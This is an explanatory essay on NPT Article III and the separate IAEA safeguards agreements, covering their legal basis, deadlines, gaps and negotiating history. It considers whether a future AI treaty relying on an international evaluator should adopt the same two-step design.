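# NPT Article III and Separate Safeguards Agreements as a Model for an AI Treaty

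## The treaty, the agency and the agreement between them

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. It opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970. Countries that join without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and Article III obliges them to accept inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna. Inspection is part of "safeguards", the accounting, monitoring and inspection by which the IAEA checks that nuclear material has not been diverted from peaceful uses to weapons. The inspectors' rights are set out in a separate safeguards agreement, which each country negotiates with the IAEA, alone or with other states. Until that agreement is in force, the inspectors have no inspection rights under the treaty.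 Anyone drafting a treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) that depends on outside testing will have to decide whether to copy this arrangement.

### Two classes of member

Article IX of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT), published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five countries that qualify are China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state, however advanced its industry. Because the date is fixed, a country that explodes a device later does not become a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty. India, which exploded a device in 1974, could join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state and would have to give up its weapons.

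Almost every state belongs to the NPT. Liou counted 191 parties in *Legally bound* (IAEA, 2022), 186 of them non-nuclear-weapon states. India, Israel and Pakistan have not joined. A party can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. Members of Iran's parliament were debating withdrawal in November 2026, Euronews reported in *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

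The nuclear-weapon states promise not to hand over nuclear weapons or help anyone else to make them (Article I), and the non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to receive or build them (Article II). In return, Article IV recognises a right to civilian nuclear energy, and Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. Peaceful uses were added late, according to *Deterring Nuclear Proliferation* (Rosenthal, Fishbone and colleagues, 2019), a textbook from Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States. Neither the American nor the Soviet first draft mentioned them, and it became clear only during the talks that many developing countries were unlikely to support a treaty that left them out. The parties still disagree about whether the nuclear-weapon states have kept their side of the bargain. They meet every five years or so to review the treaty, and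 the 2026 conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed outcome, according to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Arms Control Today, 2026).

The treaty requires inspections only in non-nuclear-weapon states. During the negotiations, the nuclear-weapon states argued that there was no point in checking whether they diverted civilian material to bombs, since they openly made bombs in dedicated plants. Many of the other governments disliked this because they expected safeguards to be a burden, and West Germany in particular was building up a large nuclear industry. Rosenthal and colleagues write that, to win them over, the United States and then Britain promised to put their own civilian facilities under IAEA safeguards voluntarily. All five nuclear-weapon states now have such agreements.

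### An older agency with its own charter

The IAEA was more than a decade old when the NPT came into force. It grew out of President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly in December 1953, in which he proposed an international body to hold nuclear material and promote its civilian use. The agency's founding charter, the *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1956), came into force on 29 July 1957.

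The IAEA's founders believed that uranium was scarce and expected the agency to act as a broker, sharing out a limited supply and controlling how buyers used it. Uranium turned out to be plentiful, and most countries preferred to buy directly from producers. The agency's inspection work grew slowly. It first applied safeguards in 1959, to natural uranium that Canada had supplied for a small Japanese research reactor.

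Three organs run the agency. All members sit in the General Conference, which meets once a year. The 35-member Board of Governors, in which no member has a veto, approves safeguards agreements and judges whether states have complied with them. The Secretariat is the permanent staff, including the inspectors, under a Director General (Rafael Grossi, at the time of writing).

The IAEA is not a party to the NPT and could not become one, because Article IX opens the treaty to states. Its authority to inspect has to come from its own charter, and the relevant clause is Article III.A.5 of the IAEA's Statute. This allows the agency to apply safeguards in three situations:

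- to material, equipment or services that the agency itself has provided;
- to a bilateral or multilateral arrangement, "at the request of the parties", as when one country sells another a reactor on condition that the IAEA watches over it;
- to any of a state's own nuclear activities, "at the request of a State".

The same clause gives the agency its authority to set up a system of controls, according to an IAEA safeguards document reprinted in a briefing book by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026).

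The IAEA therefore applies safeguards only when asked, except where it is itself the supplier. The Statute places no general duty on members to accept safeguards, so a country could be a member for decades without being inspected. Article XII gives the agency a broad right of access to "all places and data" at all times, but only for projects and arrangements it is already safeguarding, and only as far as is relevant to them. A non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT requests safeguards through a safeguards agreement. The treaty requires the state to make this request, and the Statute allows the agency to grant it.

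### What safeguards check

Nuclear power needs checking because the technology for electricity overlaps heavily with the technology for bombs. Less than one percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction, and an enrichment plant raises that share. Most power stations need fuel with a few percent and a weapon typically uses around 90 percent, but the same machines can produce both, because operators can keep enriching the uranium past the level needed for fuel. A running reactor also turns some of the uranium in its fuel into plutonium, which can form the core of a bomb once a reprocessing plant has chemically separated it. A country with an enrichment or reprocessing plant may have entirely peaceful plans, but an outsider cannot tell that from looking at the building.

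An outsider can keep track of a state's nuclear material, using a basic method that resembles a financial audit. The state records how much material it has, in what form and where, and reports this to the IAEA. Inspectors then visit to count, weigh and measure the material, and compare the results with the state's records. Between visits they rely on cameras and on tamper-evident seals, which show whether anyone has opened a container or a door.

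Iran is a current example of this. Before American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites, the IAEA estimated that Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent. Iran has not told the agency how much of its enriched uranium survived or where it is (Kelly, 2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, Reuters). Grossi said in June 2026 that the first aim of any visit would be to check whether the IAEA's seals were intact and whether any material was missing.

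The IAEA gives some material much more attention than the rest. Its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes how analysts list the technical routes by which a state could obtain weapons material and estimate whether each would take two years or less, two to five years, or longer. The most frequent and intensive checks are for short routes and those that involve separated plutonium, highly enriched uranium, enrichment or reprocessing. Even with these priorities, the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field in 2024, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations.

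Safeguards have limits that matter for any comparison with AI. They can detect that a government has taken nuclear material, but they cannot physically stop it from doing so. If inspectors find a breach, the Board reports it to the UN Security Council, which is responsible for enforcement. Confirming that declared material is where it should be is also much easier than establishing that a country has no secret stock. For 2024, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 states. For most other states, it could draw that conclusion only about the material they had declared.

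### From joining the treaty to receiving inspectors

States often sign treaties that do not yet bind them. *Signature* of a treaty like the NPT signals a state's support for the text and its intention to move toward ratification. *Ratification* is the formal act by which a signatory accepts the treaty as binding, usually after its parliament has approved. A state that did not sign can join by *accession*, which has the same legal effect as ratification, according to the IAEA's *Glossary of select depositary terms*. *Entry into force* is the moment when a treaty becomes legally binding, as defined by DIRCO, South Africa's foreign ministry. It can come long after signature. The NPT entered into force twenty months after it opened for signature, once Britain, the Soviet Union, the United States and forty other signatories had ratified it.

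An imaginary country, Norland, has a research reactor, has never tested a bomb and decides today to join the NPT. Because the treaty is already in force, Norland can no longer sign it and instead accedes by depositing a document in London, Moscow or Washington. From that day, the treaty forbids Norland to build or acquire nuclear weapons and obliges it to accept safeguards. But inspectors cannot yet demand to see the reactor, because Norland and the IAEA have not agreed on what Norland must report or on the terms for visits.

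Norland therefore has to begin talks with the IAEA on a safeguards agreement no later than the day it joins the NPT. In 1971 the Board approved a document that sets out what every such agreement should contain, and told the Director General to use it as the basis for negotiation. People in the field call it INFCIRC/153, its number in the IAEA's series of information circulars. Once the text of Norland's agreement is ready, the Board approves it and the two sides sign. Norland then completes any steps its constitution requires, and the agreement enters into force. The NPT allows eighteen months from the start of talks to entry into force. Until then, Norland does not have to send the IAEA a first report on all its nuclear material, and inspectors cannot come to check it.

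The treaty and a state's safeguards agreement therefore enter into force separately, sometimes years apart. Finland was the first country to bring an agreement of this kind into force, in 1972, so for well over a year after the NPT took effect nobody carried out inspections under it. The IAEA's *Agreement between Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency* entered into force on 15 May 1974, more than four years after the treaty did. More recently, between July 2024 and June 2025, the Board approved Somalia's agreement, and it came into force in 2026, as the European Union noted in its *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). At the end of 2024, three non-nuclear-weapon states in the NPT still had no agreement in force, and the IAEA could draw no conclusion about any of them.

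Norland's agreement is a comprehensive safeguards agreement (CSA), so called because it covers all nuclear material in the state's peaceful activities. There are two other kinds of safeguards agreement, for states that the NPT does not require to have a CSA.

| Kind of agreement | Who has one | What it covers | States, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comprehensive safeguards agreement | Non-nuclear-weapon states in the NPT | All nuclear material in peaceful activities | 182 |
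| Voluntary offer agreement | The five nuclear-weapon states | Facilities that the IAEA selects from a list the state offers | 5 |
| Item-specific agreement | India, Israel and Pakistan | Only the material, facilities and items named in it | 3 |

A protocol can add to or reduce what a comprehensive agreement requires of a state. An *Additional Protocol* is voluntary and gives the IAEA more information and access, including short-notice access to any building on a nuclear site. The Board approved the model text in 1997, and 137 of the 182 states in the table's first row had an Additional Protocol in force in 2024. A *small quantities protocol* suspends most procedures for states with little or no nuclear material. Norland would not qualify for one under the current rules because it has a reactor.

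### The question for AI

The safeguards agreement is a *second instrument*, a separate agreement that a treaty requires a state to conclude with an inspecting body. The alternative is a *single-instrument treaty*, whose own text and annexes give inspectors their rights without a further agreement. Drafters of an AI treaty could use either design, and some proposals from 2025 and 2026 already provide for inspection in some form.

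Suppose Norland joins a treaty in which every party promises to let an *international evaluator* (a body that does not yet exist and that would test AI systems or inspect AI facilities) test its most capable AI systems. A month later, the evaluator's staff ask to enter a data centre in Norland. The manager will want to know which systems they may test, whether they may see a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves), what they may copy and take away, and who is liable for a leak. If the treaty covers these questions, the staff can cite the relevant article. If it contains only the promise, someone still has to negotiate the answers with Norland, and the manager has good grounds to refuse entry until then.

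## What Article III requires of a state, and what it leaves out

The four paragraphs of Article III define what safeguards must cover, restrict nuclear exports, protect industry from interference and set a timetable for each state to conclude an agreement with the IAEA. The article is about 400 words long in the text published by UNODA, and it does not contain the words "inspector" or "inspection".

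### The four paragraphs

Under paragraph 1, each non-nuclear-weapon state promises to accept safeguards "as set forth in an agreement" that it will negotiate and conclude with the IAEA. Their "exclusive purpose" is to verify that the state keeps its treaty obligations, so that it does not divert nuclear energy from peaceful uses to weapons or other explosive devices. They must cover all "source or special fissionable material" (in practice uranium, thorium and plutonium) in all the state's peaceful nuclear activities, whether on its territory or under its control elsewhere.

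This breadth was new. Under the IAEA's earlier agreements, Rosenthal and colleagues explain, safeguards applied only to the items that a supplier had delivered, the nuclear material made with them and the facilities that contained them. A government could run a second, uninspected programme, even one for weapons, as long as it used none of those items. Paragraph 1 still leaves one gap, because it covers only "peaceful" activities and the NPT forbids explosive uses of nuclear material but not every military use. Rockwood's *Legal Framework for IAEA Safeguards* (2013) traces this gap to states that wanted to keep the option of nuclear-powered ships.

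Paragraph 2 restricts exports by every party, including the five nuclear-weapon states. No party may supply nuclear material to a non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless the material will be under "the safeguards required by this Article". The same condition applies to equipment specially designed to process, use or produce the more sensitive materials. Both restrictions apply even if the recipient has never joined the NPT.

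Paragraph 2 is the one part of Article III that works without a further agreement. If Norland, the imaginary country with a research reactor, joins the treaty and then delays its safeguards agreement, other parties may not sell it unsafeguarded fuel in the meantime. But the condition applies to the material supplied, and the paragraph does not expressly require the buyer to put its other nuclear material under safeguards. Some later regional treaties are stricter. According to Rockwood, the Pelindaba Treaty, which makes Africa a nuclear-weapon-free zone, bars such exports to non-nuclear-weapon states without a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and its Central Asian counterpart also requires an Additional Protocol. The IAEA does not check whether exporters obey paragraph 2, although safeguards agreements require states to report some of their exports.

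Under paragraph 3, safeguards must respect the right to civilian nuclear energy in Article IV and avoid "hampering the economic or technological development" of the parties. Governments worried that foreign inspectors would take industrial secrets home. The paragraph gives a state's negotiators an argument against intrusive terms, but it too leaves the limits on intrusion to be set in the later agreements.

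Under paragraph 4, the non-nuclear-weapon states "shall conclude agreements" with the IAEA by a set deadline, either individually or together with other states. The joint option accommodated Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community.

### A duty to reach a result

Under Article III, a state must "conclude" a safeguards agreement, which requires more than negotiating. Paragraph 4 sets a date by which the agreement must be in force. If Norland's diplomats attended every meeting for eighteen months and objected in good faith to every draft, Norland would still be in breach. Article VI, on disarmament, obliges the parties only "to pursue negotiations in good faith", and a government could comply with that wording even if the talks failed. The International Court of Justice went further in a 1996 advisory opinion and held that states must also bring the disarmament talks to a conclusion, whereas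 the text of Article III already requires a result.

Even so, Norland has promised only to make an agreement. It has not yet consented to inspection, because its consent to particular visits on particular terms will be in that agreement. It can keep its promise only if the IAEA also agrees, and the NPT cannot set the agency a deadline because the agency is not a party. The treaty has no rule for a delay that is the IAEA's fault.

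Lawyers disagree about whether Article III also obliges a state to comply with its safeguards agreement once it has one. Arms Control Law's *Does Noncompliance with a CSA Per Se Constitute Breach of the NPT?* (2013), an extract from a book by the legal scholar Daniel Joyner, argues for a narrow reading, in which the operative duty is in paragraph 4 and the first three paragraphs only describe the kind of agreement a state has to make. On this reading, a state that breaks its safeguards agreement does not automatically breach the NPT. Joyner's main reason is that international law already requires states to keep their agreements, so a second promise in paragraph 1 would be redundant. Those who take the broader view cite the wording of paragraph 1, under which safeguards "shall be applied" to all the material it covers.

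The redundancy argument is not very convincing. A state makes its safeguards agreement with the IAEA, but it owes its NPT obligations to all the other parties to the treaty. If paragraph 1 obliges a state to comply with its safeguards agreement, a violation gives those parties a complaint of their own that they would otherwise lack. Joyner also accepts that a court could find a breach of Article III where a state had seriously violated its safeguards agreement, so the two readings are closer than they look. The choice between them hardly matters for a state with no agreement, because under both readings the state is in breach once the deadline for concluding one has passed, and inspectors still may not enter.

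### Can a treaty give rights to an outside body?

Norland can promise nearly 200 governments to accept safeguards and still lawfully turn an inspector away, partly because the IAEA is not a party to that promise. Like contracts, treaties generally create rights and duties only for those who make them. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), the main code in this field, has a section on how treaties affect states that have not joined them. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties Between States and International Organizations* (1986) covers organisations as well. Under its Article 34, in the text published by the Organization of American States (OAS), a treaty creates no rights or obligations for an outside organisation without that organisation's consent.

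One objection is that the IAEA would presumably have been glad to consent. Under Article 36 of the same convention, an outside organisation acquires a right under a treaty if the parties intend to give it that right and the organisation assents under its own rules. The NPT's drafters could therefore have written that IAEA inspectors "shall have access" to every nuclear facility in a non-nuclear-weapon state, and the IAEA could have accepted. The IAEA's Statute would not obviously have prevented this, since it lets the agency apply safeguards to a multilateral arrangement, such as the NPT, at the request of the parties. One could even argue that joining the NPT already amounts to a request, and that the Statute's broad right of access to "all places and data" follows from it.

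This argument fails for the NPT because of the wording of paragraph 1. The parties agreed to accept safeguards "as set forth in an agreement", which is poor evidence that they meant to give the IAEA a right of entry before any agreement existed. Article 36 also requires an organisation that exercises a right to respect the conditions attached to it. Even if paragraph 1 did give the IAEA a right, the most natural reading is that the right is conditional on a safeguards agreement.

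In her guide for the IAEA, Rockwood describes the safeguards provisions of the agency's Statute as "not self-executing", meaning that they have no effect in a country until someone takes a further step. Fisher (2023) uses the same phrase. Rockwood writes that the IAEA needs the state's consent, and that a safeguards agreement is the most common way of giving it. An IAEA (2021) brief likewise treats the agreements as the legal basis for applying safeguards in a state.

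So the drafters chose to use a separate agreement, and treaty law did not force them to. This conclusion needs some caution because neither convention quite fits the case. The 1969 rules on outsiders refer to states. The 1986 rules also refer to organisations, but that convention covers only treaties with at least one organisation as a party, and all the NPT's parties are states. The United Nations also lists the 1986 convention as not yet in force because it lacks the 35 ratifications it needs from states, and it would not apply to older treaties in any case. A lawyer would have to argue from the 1986 convention by analogy.

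It is harder for a treaty to impose duties on an outside organisation than to give it rights. Under Article 35 of the 1986 convention, the organisation has an obligation under a treaty only if it expressly accepts that obligation in writing. Governments that admit inspectors usually want promises in return, for instance that the inspectors will protect commercial secrets. A treaty could give an existing inspectorate every right it needs, but the inspectorate would still have to accept those promises in writing before they bound it.

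### The deadlines

Paragraph 4 sets a deadline for starting talks and requires the agreement to enter into force within eighteen months of the day they actually start. The original parties had to start within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force on 5 March 1970, which meant by 1 September 1970. A state that started on that last day had until 1 March 1972 to bring its agreement into force. *Ready for negotiation* (1971), an article in the IAEA's bulletin, accordingly gave the end of February 1972 as the deadline for most of the states that had ratified. A state that joins the treaty later must start talks by the day it joins.

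| Case | Talks begin | Agreement due in force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An original party that starts on the last permitted day | 1 September 1970 | 1 March 1972 |
| Norland joins on 1 January 2027 and starts talks that day | 1 January 2027 | 1 July 2028 |
| Norland joins on 1 January 2027 but started talks six months earlier | 1 July 2026 | 1 January 2028 |

As the last row shows, a state that starts negotiating early also has to finish early, at least on a literal reading. The agreement has to enter into force by the deadline, so signing it in Vienna is not enough. If Norland's parliament has to approve the agreement, it must do so within the same eighteen months.

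The treaty does not define the start of negotiations, which could be a formal meeting or perhaps a letter asking the IAEA for a draft. A state that never opens talks has missed the date for starting them, but strictly speaking its eighteen months have not begun to run. The sensible solution is to count from the last day on which the state could lawfully have started, though a government looking for excuses could point out that the treaty does not contain this rule.

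### What is missing

The NPT set these dates but did not include a text for states to sign, although a draft agreement between an unnamed state and the IAEA, now in the Wilson Center's digital archive, dates from 1968, the year the treaty opened for signature. A committee to work out what the agreements should contain first met in June 1970, three months after the treaty entered into force. The IAEA reported at the time that nearly 50 governments took part and that they finished on 10 March 1971, after 82 meetings. A state that opened talks on 1 September 1970 had by then used more than six of its eighteen months. The resulting document, INFCIRC/153, was still not a text ready for signature. A complete model agreement followed only in 1974, according to Rockwood, two years after the first deadline.

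The treaty also makes no arrangement for the period before an agreement takes effect. It neither requires a new party to submit a provisional list of its nuclear material nor allows visits on temporary terms. Some countries already have an older, item-specific agreement when they join. That agreement continues until the comprehensive one replaces it, but it covers only the items it names.

Finally, the treaty states no penalty for concluding a safeguards agreement late. Squassoni (2006), in *NPT Compliance Issues*, a report for the US Congress, notes that the treaty does not say how to assess compliance, resolve disputes about it or respond to a violation. Even on Joyner's narrow reading, a state that fails to conclude a safeguards agreement breaches Article III, but as he points out in the Arms Control Law extract, the NPT has no body with the authority to rule on a breach. The treaty also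 does not send disputes to the International Court of Justice.

General treaty law gives the other parties little recourse. If one party commits a "material breach", which includes violating a provision essential to the treaty's purpose, the others may suspend or end the treaty in their relations with it, but only if they all agree. Some 190 governments are very unlikely to agree unanimously. Even if they did, the remedy would be perverse, because punishing Norland for a late inspection agreement could release it from its promise not to build weapons.

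The IAEA's own compliance procedure does not help either, because it is for states that violate a safeguards agreement, and a late state has not yet concluded one. Rosenthal and colleagues mention a more general clause in the Statute, which calls on the agency to notify the Security Council when its activities raise questions of international peace and security. The IAEA could perhaps use this clause against a late state that seemed to be building a bomb, but it would be a poor fit for a state that has one research reactor and is late because its parliament is slow.

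### The five nuclear-weapon states

The deadline in paragraph 4 does not apply to the five nuclear-weapon states, because that paragraph, like paragraph 1, places duties only on non-nuclear-weapon states. Paragraph 2, on exports, is the only part of Article III that independently places a duty on the five.

The nuclear-weapon states' safeguards agreements rest on voluntary offers. The US State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation describes the origin of the American offer in its introduction to the *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*. In 1967 Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community objected that inspection would slow down their nuclear companies and expose trade secrets, while American competitors would not be inspected. Negotiators failed to find treaty language that would also cover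 the nuclear-weapon states. On 2 December President Johnson promised to let the IAEA apply safeguards to all American nuclear activities except "those with direct national security significance", and Britain made a similar offer two days later.

The two countries had as many eligible facilities as all the non-nuclear-weapon states put together, so inspecting everything they offered would have required the IAEA to double its safeguards budget. Australia led a group of states that proposed a cheaper arrangement, in which the IAEA would fully inspect only plants that had advanced designs or mattered for international competition.

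The American agreement entered into force on 9 December 1980, thirteen years after Johnson's promise. The United States gave the IAEA a list of more than 200 facilities, and early in 1981 the agency picked two power reactors and a fuel fabrication plant. In the facilities it selects, the IAEA follows the same procedures as in a non-nuclear-weapon state. But the United States decides which facilities are on the list and can remove one if it becomes relevant to national security. It can also move nuclear material from a listed facility to one that the IAEA may not inspect. The agreements of the other four nuclear-weapon states vary in how much of their civilian industry they cover. According to Rockwood, all five agreements leave the IAEA free to inspect some, all or none of what the state offers, and let the state withdraw material or facilities once it has notified the agency.

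## Why the treaty left inspection to a later agreement

The United States and the Soviet Union tried several other versions of Article III before they settled on its two-step design. The words "as set forth in an agreement" entered the draft only in November 1967, more than two years after the first American text, and the Soviet Union accepted them in January 1968.

| Date | Whose draft | What non-nuclear-weapon states would have to do |
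| --- | --- | --- |
| August 1965 | United States | Cooperate in applying IAEA "or equivalent" safeguards, like every other party |
| September 1965 | Soviet Union | Nothing about safeguards |
| March 1967 | United States | Let the IAEA check any other inspectorate they use, and accept IAEA safeguards if nobody had agreed how within three years |
| 24 August 1967 | Both | Article left blank |
| 1 September 1967 | Soviet Union, officially | Accept IAEA safeguards under the agency's existing system; they "may" conclude agreements |
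| 2 November 1967 | United States | Accept safeguards "as set forth in an agreement" with the IAEA, which they "shall" conclude |
| 18 January 1968 | Both | The same as in November |

### The quarrel over Euratom

George Bunn, who helped negotiate the treaty for the United States, describes the 1965 clause as tentative and vague in his *Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article* (2006). When the head of the American delegation presented it to the disarmament conference in Geneva, he said that it did not contain precise obligations. The United States could not offer anything firmer because its allies disagreed about who should inspect them.

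The word "equivalent" was included for Euratom, which had its own inspectors. Its six members were Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany. France had nuclear weapons and no intention of signing, so the argument was about the other five. West Germany and Italy did not want IAEA inspectors in their plants, partly because some inspectors might be Soviet citizens. The Soviet Union insisted on IAEA inspection in all five countries. It regarded Euratom's system as self-inspection by NATO members and worried mainly about a West German bomb. Some Americans also disliked the precedent of regional inspection. The Soviet negotiator Roland Timerbaev, in *Russia And Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* (1999), cites an American memorandum warning that other regions would want their own inspectorates, a "Sovatom" or an "Arabatom".

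There was also a legal obstacle. A formerly secret official history of the negotiations, released by the U.S. Department of State (2018), records how the American delegation explained it to the Soviets. Euratom owned all the fissionable material in civilian use in its member countries, and even host-country officials needed its consent to inspect four of its facilities. An agreement between the IAEA and the Belgian government alone, for example, would not have been enough.

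By the end of 1966 Moscow and Washington both accepted that safeguards should be compulsory for non-nuclear-weapon states, but they still could not agree on whether to name the IAEA as the inspector. On 24 August 1967 they gave the conference identical draft treaties in which Article III was only a heading. Bunn dates this draft to 1966, apparently by mistake. Timerbaev dates it to August 1967 and notes that the American amendments of March 1966 had not changed the earlier safeguards clause. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), a collection of declassified documents, includes the August 1967 draft and confirms that it had no language on safeguards.

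### Bookkeepers, accountants and a cable car

Adrian Fisher, deputy director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), suggested a possible compromise. He compared Euratom's inspectors to a company's bookkeepers and the IAEA's to the outside accountants who check the books from time to time. Euratom would keep its system and the IAEA would verify that it worked. When the Americans raised the idea with experts from the Euratom countries, some were interested and others opposed it. The comparison also left open how thoroughly the IAEA would check, since an accountant can do anything from reading the ledger to counting the stock.

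During 1967 Bunn and a colleague held informal talks with two members of the Soviet delegation, though none of them had permission to offer anything new. On a cable-car ride above Montreux, Timerbaev, one of the Soviet delegates, suggested that non-nuclear-weapon states might accept IAEA safeguards "either individually or together with other states". Moscow would not allow the treaty to name Euratom, but this wording would let Euratom's members negotiate as a group. Bunn called the idea an agreement about agreements. According to his memoir, which Timerbaev quotes, it was attractive because it postponed the debate about how much the IAEA would do in the Euratom countries.

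Bunn wrote a draft around this phrase, borrowing from the treaty that had just made Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone, from the IAEA's own documents and from Fisher's accountants. The four men revised it together. Since nobody had authority to propose it, the Americans reported it to Washington as a Soviet draft and the Soviets reported it to Moscow as an American one. Dean Rusk, the US Secretary of State, was among the few who knew. According to Timerbaev, the trick nearly failed when the American ambassador in Moscow attributed the text to Roshchin, the chief Soviet delegate, and Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, attributed it to Foster, the head of the American delegation.

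This account comes from two of the participants, Bunn and Timerbaev, and Timerbaev had read Bunn's memoir before he wrote his own account. The official history is a useful check because it draws on the cables. In it, two other Soviet delegates first suggest the phrase "individually or together with other states" in late August 1967, and Roshchin offers the draft itself as a "Soviet compromise" on 1 September. These details seem to contradict the two men's account, but they are also what one would expect if the delegates had disguised their cables, as both men say. Timerbaev had returned to Moscow by then, so his colleagues may have been repeating his suggestion. The history does not establish who thought of the phrase, but it confirms that the phrase came from the Soviet side and that both delegations understood it to mean Euratom.

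The September draft also contained the timetable that is still in the treaty. The Americans had wanted to give states three years to conclude their agreements, and Italy had wanted five, but the Soviet delegation's instructions allowed only eighteen months. With the 180 days for starting talks, that made two years in all, which Roshchin defended by saying that it came from the Latin American treaty.

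### "The controlling document"

Under the September draft, a state would have accepted "International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards", with procedures taken from the agency's existing system. West Germany objected that this would freeze the existing rules, because changing them might require amending the treaty. Japan had the same fear. West Germany also wanted the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check Euratom's own system, and complained that the draft would let Euratom negotiate only how the IAEA's safeguards applied to it.

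Britain suggested a way round this in October. States would accept safeguards "as set forth in an agreement to be negotiated", and the treaty would not describe the safeguards any further. A West German draft later that month used very similar words. The Americans put this wording into their proposal of 2 November. Fisher explained to Roshchin that the IAEA always made an agreement with a country before it applied safeguards there, and that this agreement was "the controlling document".

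Roshchin replied that it was not clear what kind of safeguards would emerge from the later negotiations. He wanted the words "IAEA safeguards" back in the sentence, but West Germany would not accept any text that contained them. The British thought the two sides differed only by a comma, but the deadlock lasted into December, when two senior State Department officials proposed giving up on compulsory inspection and merely calling on states to work towards a safeguards system. ACDA objected that this would look like a defeat and that Congress would be hostile.

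The Soviet Union gave way in January 1968. In exchange, Fisher said publicly that the agreements must enable the IAEA to provide assurance that no diversion was taking place. The draft treaty of 18 January contained the November wording, which is today's Article III apart from minor changes.

The treaty has no provision for states that miss the deadline for a safeguards agreement. The American draft of March 1967 had included an automatic fallback, which diplomats called a "guillotine": IAEA safeguards would apply if no agreement was ready after three years. In October the five Euratom states agreed on five principles for Article III, one of which was that it should have no guillotine. Roshchin raised the matter again in the last days before the draft was ready, asking Fisher to comment on a statement that IAEA control would apply to the Euratom countries after two years even without an agreement.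 Fisher answered that Euratom's system would continue, and the treaty included no automatic fallback. The drafters had therefore considered late agreements, and they probably left out a fallback because the states with the most to inspect would not have signed a treaty that contained one.

### Eighty-two meetings in Vienna

The treaty now required agreements whose contents nobody had settled. In April 1970, a month after the treaty entered into force, the IAEA's Board of Governors set up the Safeguards Committee to work them out, as Vestergaard (2016) recounts in *The History of the Starting Point*. The committee was open to every member of the agency, including those that had not joined the NPT, and it held 82 meetings, the last in March 1971.

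In *safeguards*, a set of articles by five participants, the West German representative Ungerer (1971) describes what the different groups of states wanted. States that had ratified the treaty and had little nuclear industry were in a hurry because their time limit had already started. Some other states sided with them because they wanted safeguards to start early and would have liked to apply the IAEA's existing rules. The big industrial states had signed but were waiting to see the terms before they ratified. Among these, countries outside Euratom insisted on being treated as well as its members. Governments that had not signed mainly wanted to avoid paying for other states' inspections.

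The existing rules did not fit the NPT's wider coverage. The IAEA reported in 1971 that the committee reached a consensus on each difficult point without a vote. Much of the work took place outside the boardroom. Peter Kelly, a British delegate, recalled that people stopped confronting one another there and took their disagreements to the lounge or nearby restaurants.

The committee reached consensus, but Ryukichi Imai of the Japan Atomic Power Company, another of the five contributors, wrote that delegates did not always share the same understanding of what they had agreed to write down. He blamed this partly on lack of time. As a result, the committee left a great deal to "subsidiary arrangements", the technical documents that each state would later work out with the IAEA. The treaty had already deferred these details once, to the safeguards agreements. The Board approved the last of the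 committee's three reports on 20 April 1971.

Euratom's members had handed it some of their powers, notably on safeguards, so a standard agreement between one state and the IAEA had to be adapted through further negotiation. The five non-nuclear-weapon states, Euratom and the IAEA signed a joint agreement on 5 April 1973. The five ratified the NPT together on 2 May 1975, and the agreement entered into force on 21 February 1977, almost seven years after the NPT did. Documents at the National Security Archive show that West Germany was still undecided in the months after the NPT negotiations and that Italy was not ready to sign in 1968, although Bunn remembers all five signing the treaty on its first day, 1 July 1968.

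### Why two steps?

The simplest explanation, that the IAEA already existed and already worked through agreements, accounts for the form of the second instrument but not for its open terms. Fisher's remark about the controlling document supports this explanation, as does Bunn's observation that the IAEA's was the only international nuclear inspection system that both superpowers had helped to create. But the agency also had standard rules, and the September draft relied on both those rules and the agency's practice of making agreements. With that text, the later agreements might have been close to a formality, so the drafters must have had some other reason for leaving the terms open.

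Disagreement about the terms better explains the decision to defer them, and the evidence for it is stronger. On 11 September 1967 the Soviet delegates agreed with Bunn that Article III could establish only general principles and that the exact terms would have to wait for talks with the IAEA. In October the US government told its allies much the same in a memorandum (Schaetzel 1967, *Aide-Memoire to Commissioner Martino by Robert Schaetzel*). The US government accepted the Soviet text on the ground that the Euratom states could negotiate collectively. The Americans expected a result anywhere between full duplication of Euratom's inspections and a mere check of its paperwork. In November Fisher concluded from a German memorandum that Bonn took "verification" to mean no IAEA inspectors in the Euratom area, while he had always assumed that the IAEA would have an inspection system covering everyone.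 Governments that disagreed this much could accept the same article because it left their disagreement unresolved.

Bargaining power also played a part, though its importance is harder to judge. When Foster recommended the September draft to Washington, he listed as one advantage that the Euratom states could start talks early and withhold ratification if those talks "became sticky". The US government repeated the point to the allies in October, and in February 1968 it advised them to withhold ratification rather than attach formal reservations to the treaty. Bunn writes that this option gave these states enough leverage to protect Euratom's position in the negotiations on INFCIRC/153. Ungerer, writing at the time, thought that a failure in the committee negotiating that document would have impeded ratification in a number of countries.

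This evidence shows that the negotiators foresaw the leverage and that the Euratom states used it, but not that anyone invented the two-step design to create it. The Americans seem to have offered the design mainly to reassure reluctant allies. All that can be said with confidence is that it helped make an unfinished article acceptable to them.

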